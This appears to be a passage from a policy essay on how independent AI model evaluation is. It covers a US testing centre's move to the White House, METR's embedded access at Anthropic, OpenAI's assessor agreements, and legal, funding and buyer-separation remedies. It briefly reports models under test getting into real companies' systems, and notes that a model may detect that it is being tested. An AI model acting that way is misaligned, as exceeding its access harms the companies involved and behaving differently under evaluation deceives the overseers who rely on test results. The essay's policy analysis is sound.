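A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Independence is not much use to the centre if nobody listens to it, but critics fear that the White House will alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

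The critics have the better argument, because the testers would work for the people who bargain with developers over releases. According to Reuters, three senior staff would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their offices made the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. Those officials would be embarrassed by an alarming result if they had promised a company a launch date, or by a reassuring one if they wanted to hold the model back. The centre will probably keep testing models for other agencies, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* questions whether it can still share the findings with the public.

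### Private evaluators inside developers

Some developers now let private evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It set out the terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

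The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners have a legal right to be inside a bank, but their findings about it are normally confidential. METR can tell the public more, but it can stay only as long as Anthropic allows.

On 5 November METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The right to publish clearly had some value, because an evaluator worried about losing access would have been tempted to leave that conclusion out.

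Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since details of how a company made its research faster would be very useful to its rivals. But a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. A security-cleared official at a public institute could read the full version and report whether the redactions went further than necessary.

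These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information on the condition that its communications and legal staff approve the report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A three-month delay would matter because a department might sign a two-year contract in the meantime.

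An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees being willing to talk to it. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

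Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. A company needs rules about its secrets, and people can break those rules while doing safety work. Whoever is right, an engineer who has read about the case will hesitate before answering an evaluator's awkward question. Embedded evaluators therefore need written rules on what employees may tell them, and a promise that nobody will lose their job for an answer the rules allow.

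### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. The American centre added three developers in May without any new law, while Congress has been debating AI bills for years. The parties can also change the terms as models change, which matters when a test designed for chatbots is of little use for an agent that works for days.

The second advantage is deeper access. A statute has to list what a developer must hand over, and the company's lawyers will make sure it hands over only that. Much of what a tester needs is hard to list, such as an engineer's remark that the model behaved oddly in an internal trial last month, or a suggestion for a better way to get past its refusals. People share such things with testers they trust, and it is easier to trust testers who don't fine them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that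 outside evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated, so developers' willingness to share will become more valuable.

This is a good argument against replacing cooperation with compulsion, but a weaker one against adding a legal minimum. Tax inspectors and aircraft accident investigators have legal powers, and plenty of companies still cooperate beyond what the law requires. Voluntary access is also least reliable when it is most needed. A developer with a lead to defend or a share sale coming has more to lose from a bad report than it did when relations were friendly, and it can decline access without breaking any promise. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said after the summer's incidents, in which models under test got into real companies' systems, that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold wants compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate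 and a better view of how developers use models internally.

### A legal right of access

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it can also fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The access power is more useful for testing models already on the European market than for testing them before release, and it depends on the developer wanting to sell there. If Britain required early access by law, a developer could launch elsewhere first. A British law also could not override an American export control.

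A legal right would therefore help most in the United States, where the leading developers are. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark already provides the foundation of a compulsory system. Congress could add fixed time limits and court appeals, which would also protect developers. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models on short notice, a statute setting out what officials must show first would have given the company a basis for objecting.

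Legal access doesn't guarantee that evaluators are skilled or make the evidence reliable, since a model may detect that it is being tested. London Underground was entitled to ask what Metronet was spending, but that didn't help much because Metronet's own figures were poor.

### Publication, money and the buyer

A right to publish would have to bind the evaluator's own government as well as the developer. Researchers who find security holes in software often give the maker 90 days to fix them, then publish whether or not the maker agrees. An institute could follow a similar rule, but send findings on a short list of subjects, such as biological weapons, to a legislative committee instead. With a fixed date, nobody would have to negotiate the release of each report. American law already protects the yearly assessments by the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories from alteration. The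 testing centre has no such protection, and its publications stopped without public explanation.

Separate funding addresses a different weakness, the centre's small and insecure budget. Its $10 million is tiny beside what any developer spends on testing, and the president and Congress can cut it in any year. A levy on developers, set by Congress, could raise much more, and no single company could withdraw its share in protest. But a levy works only if companies can't choose their evaluator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could switch regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to it in March 2007, a few months before the company had a severe cash crisis. Congress abolished the office in 2010. Competing private certifiers, which Ball proposes, would need some protection against the same problem.

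The evaluator should also be separate from the buyer. Under the executive order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help the same agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. Such an agency might prefer to keep an unusually capable model for itself a little longer, or be reluctant to report a flaw in a tool it relies on. Britain has a milder form of the problem, since the institute sits in the department that also seeks investment from developers.

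The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes are sensible and would need few new institutions. But the Pentagon would designate the research centres and already funds much of their work, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which is the biggest buyer.

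Separating evaluators from buyers has a drawback, because buyers know how they use a model and have good reason to test it honestly when their own staff will suffer if it fails. The Pentagon should therefore keep its own acceptance tests, but a separate body should make the judgements that other people rely on. Congress separated similar roles in nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted and licensed reactors. Such a separation needs protection even when it is written into law. Congress created an office in 1983 to test weapons independently of the officials who buy them, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

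Most of these remedies require legislation, but an institute could start by publishing, on the day a major model came out, whether it had tested the model, for how many days and with what kind of access. That would reveal no trade secrets, and the pensions department could ask its supplier about any gap in testing before signing a contract.
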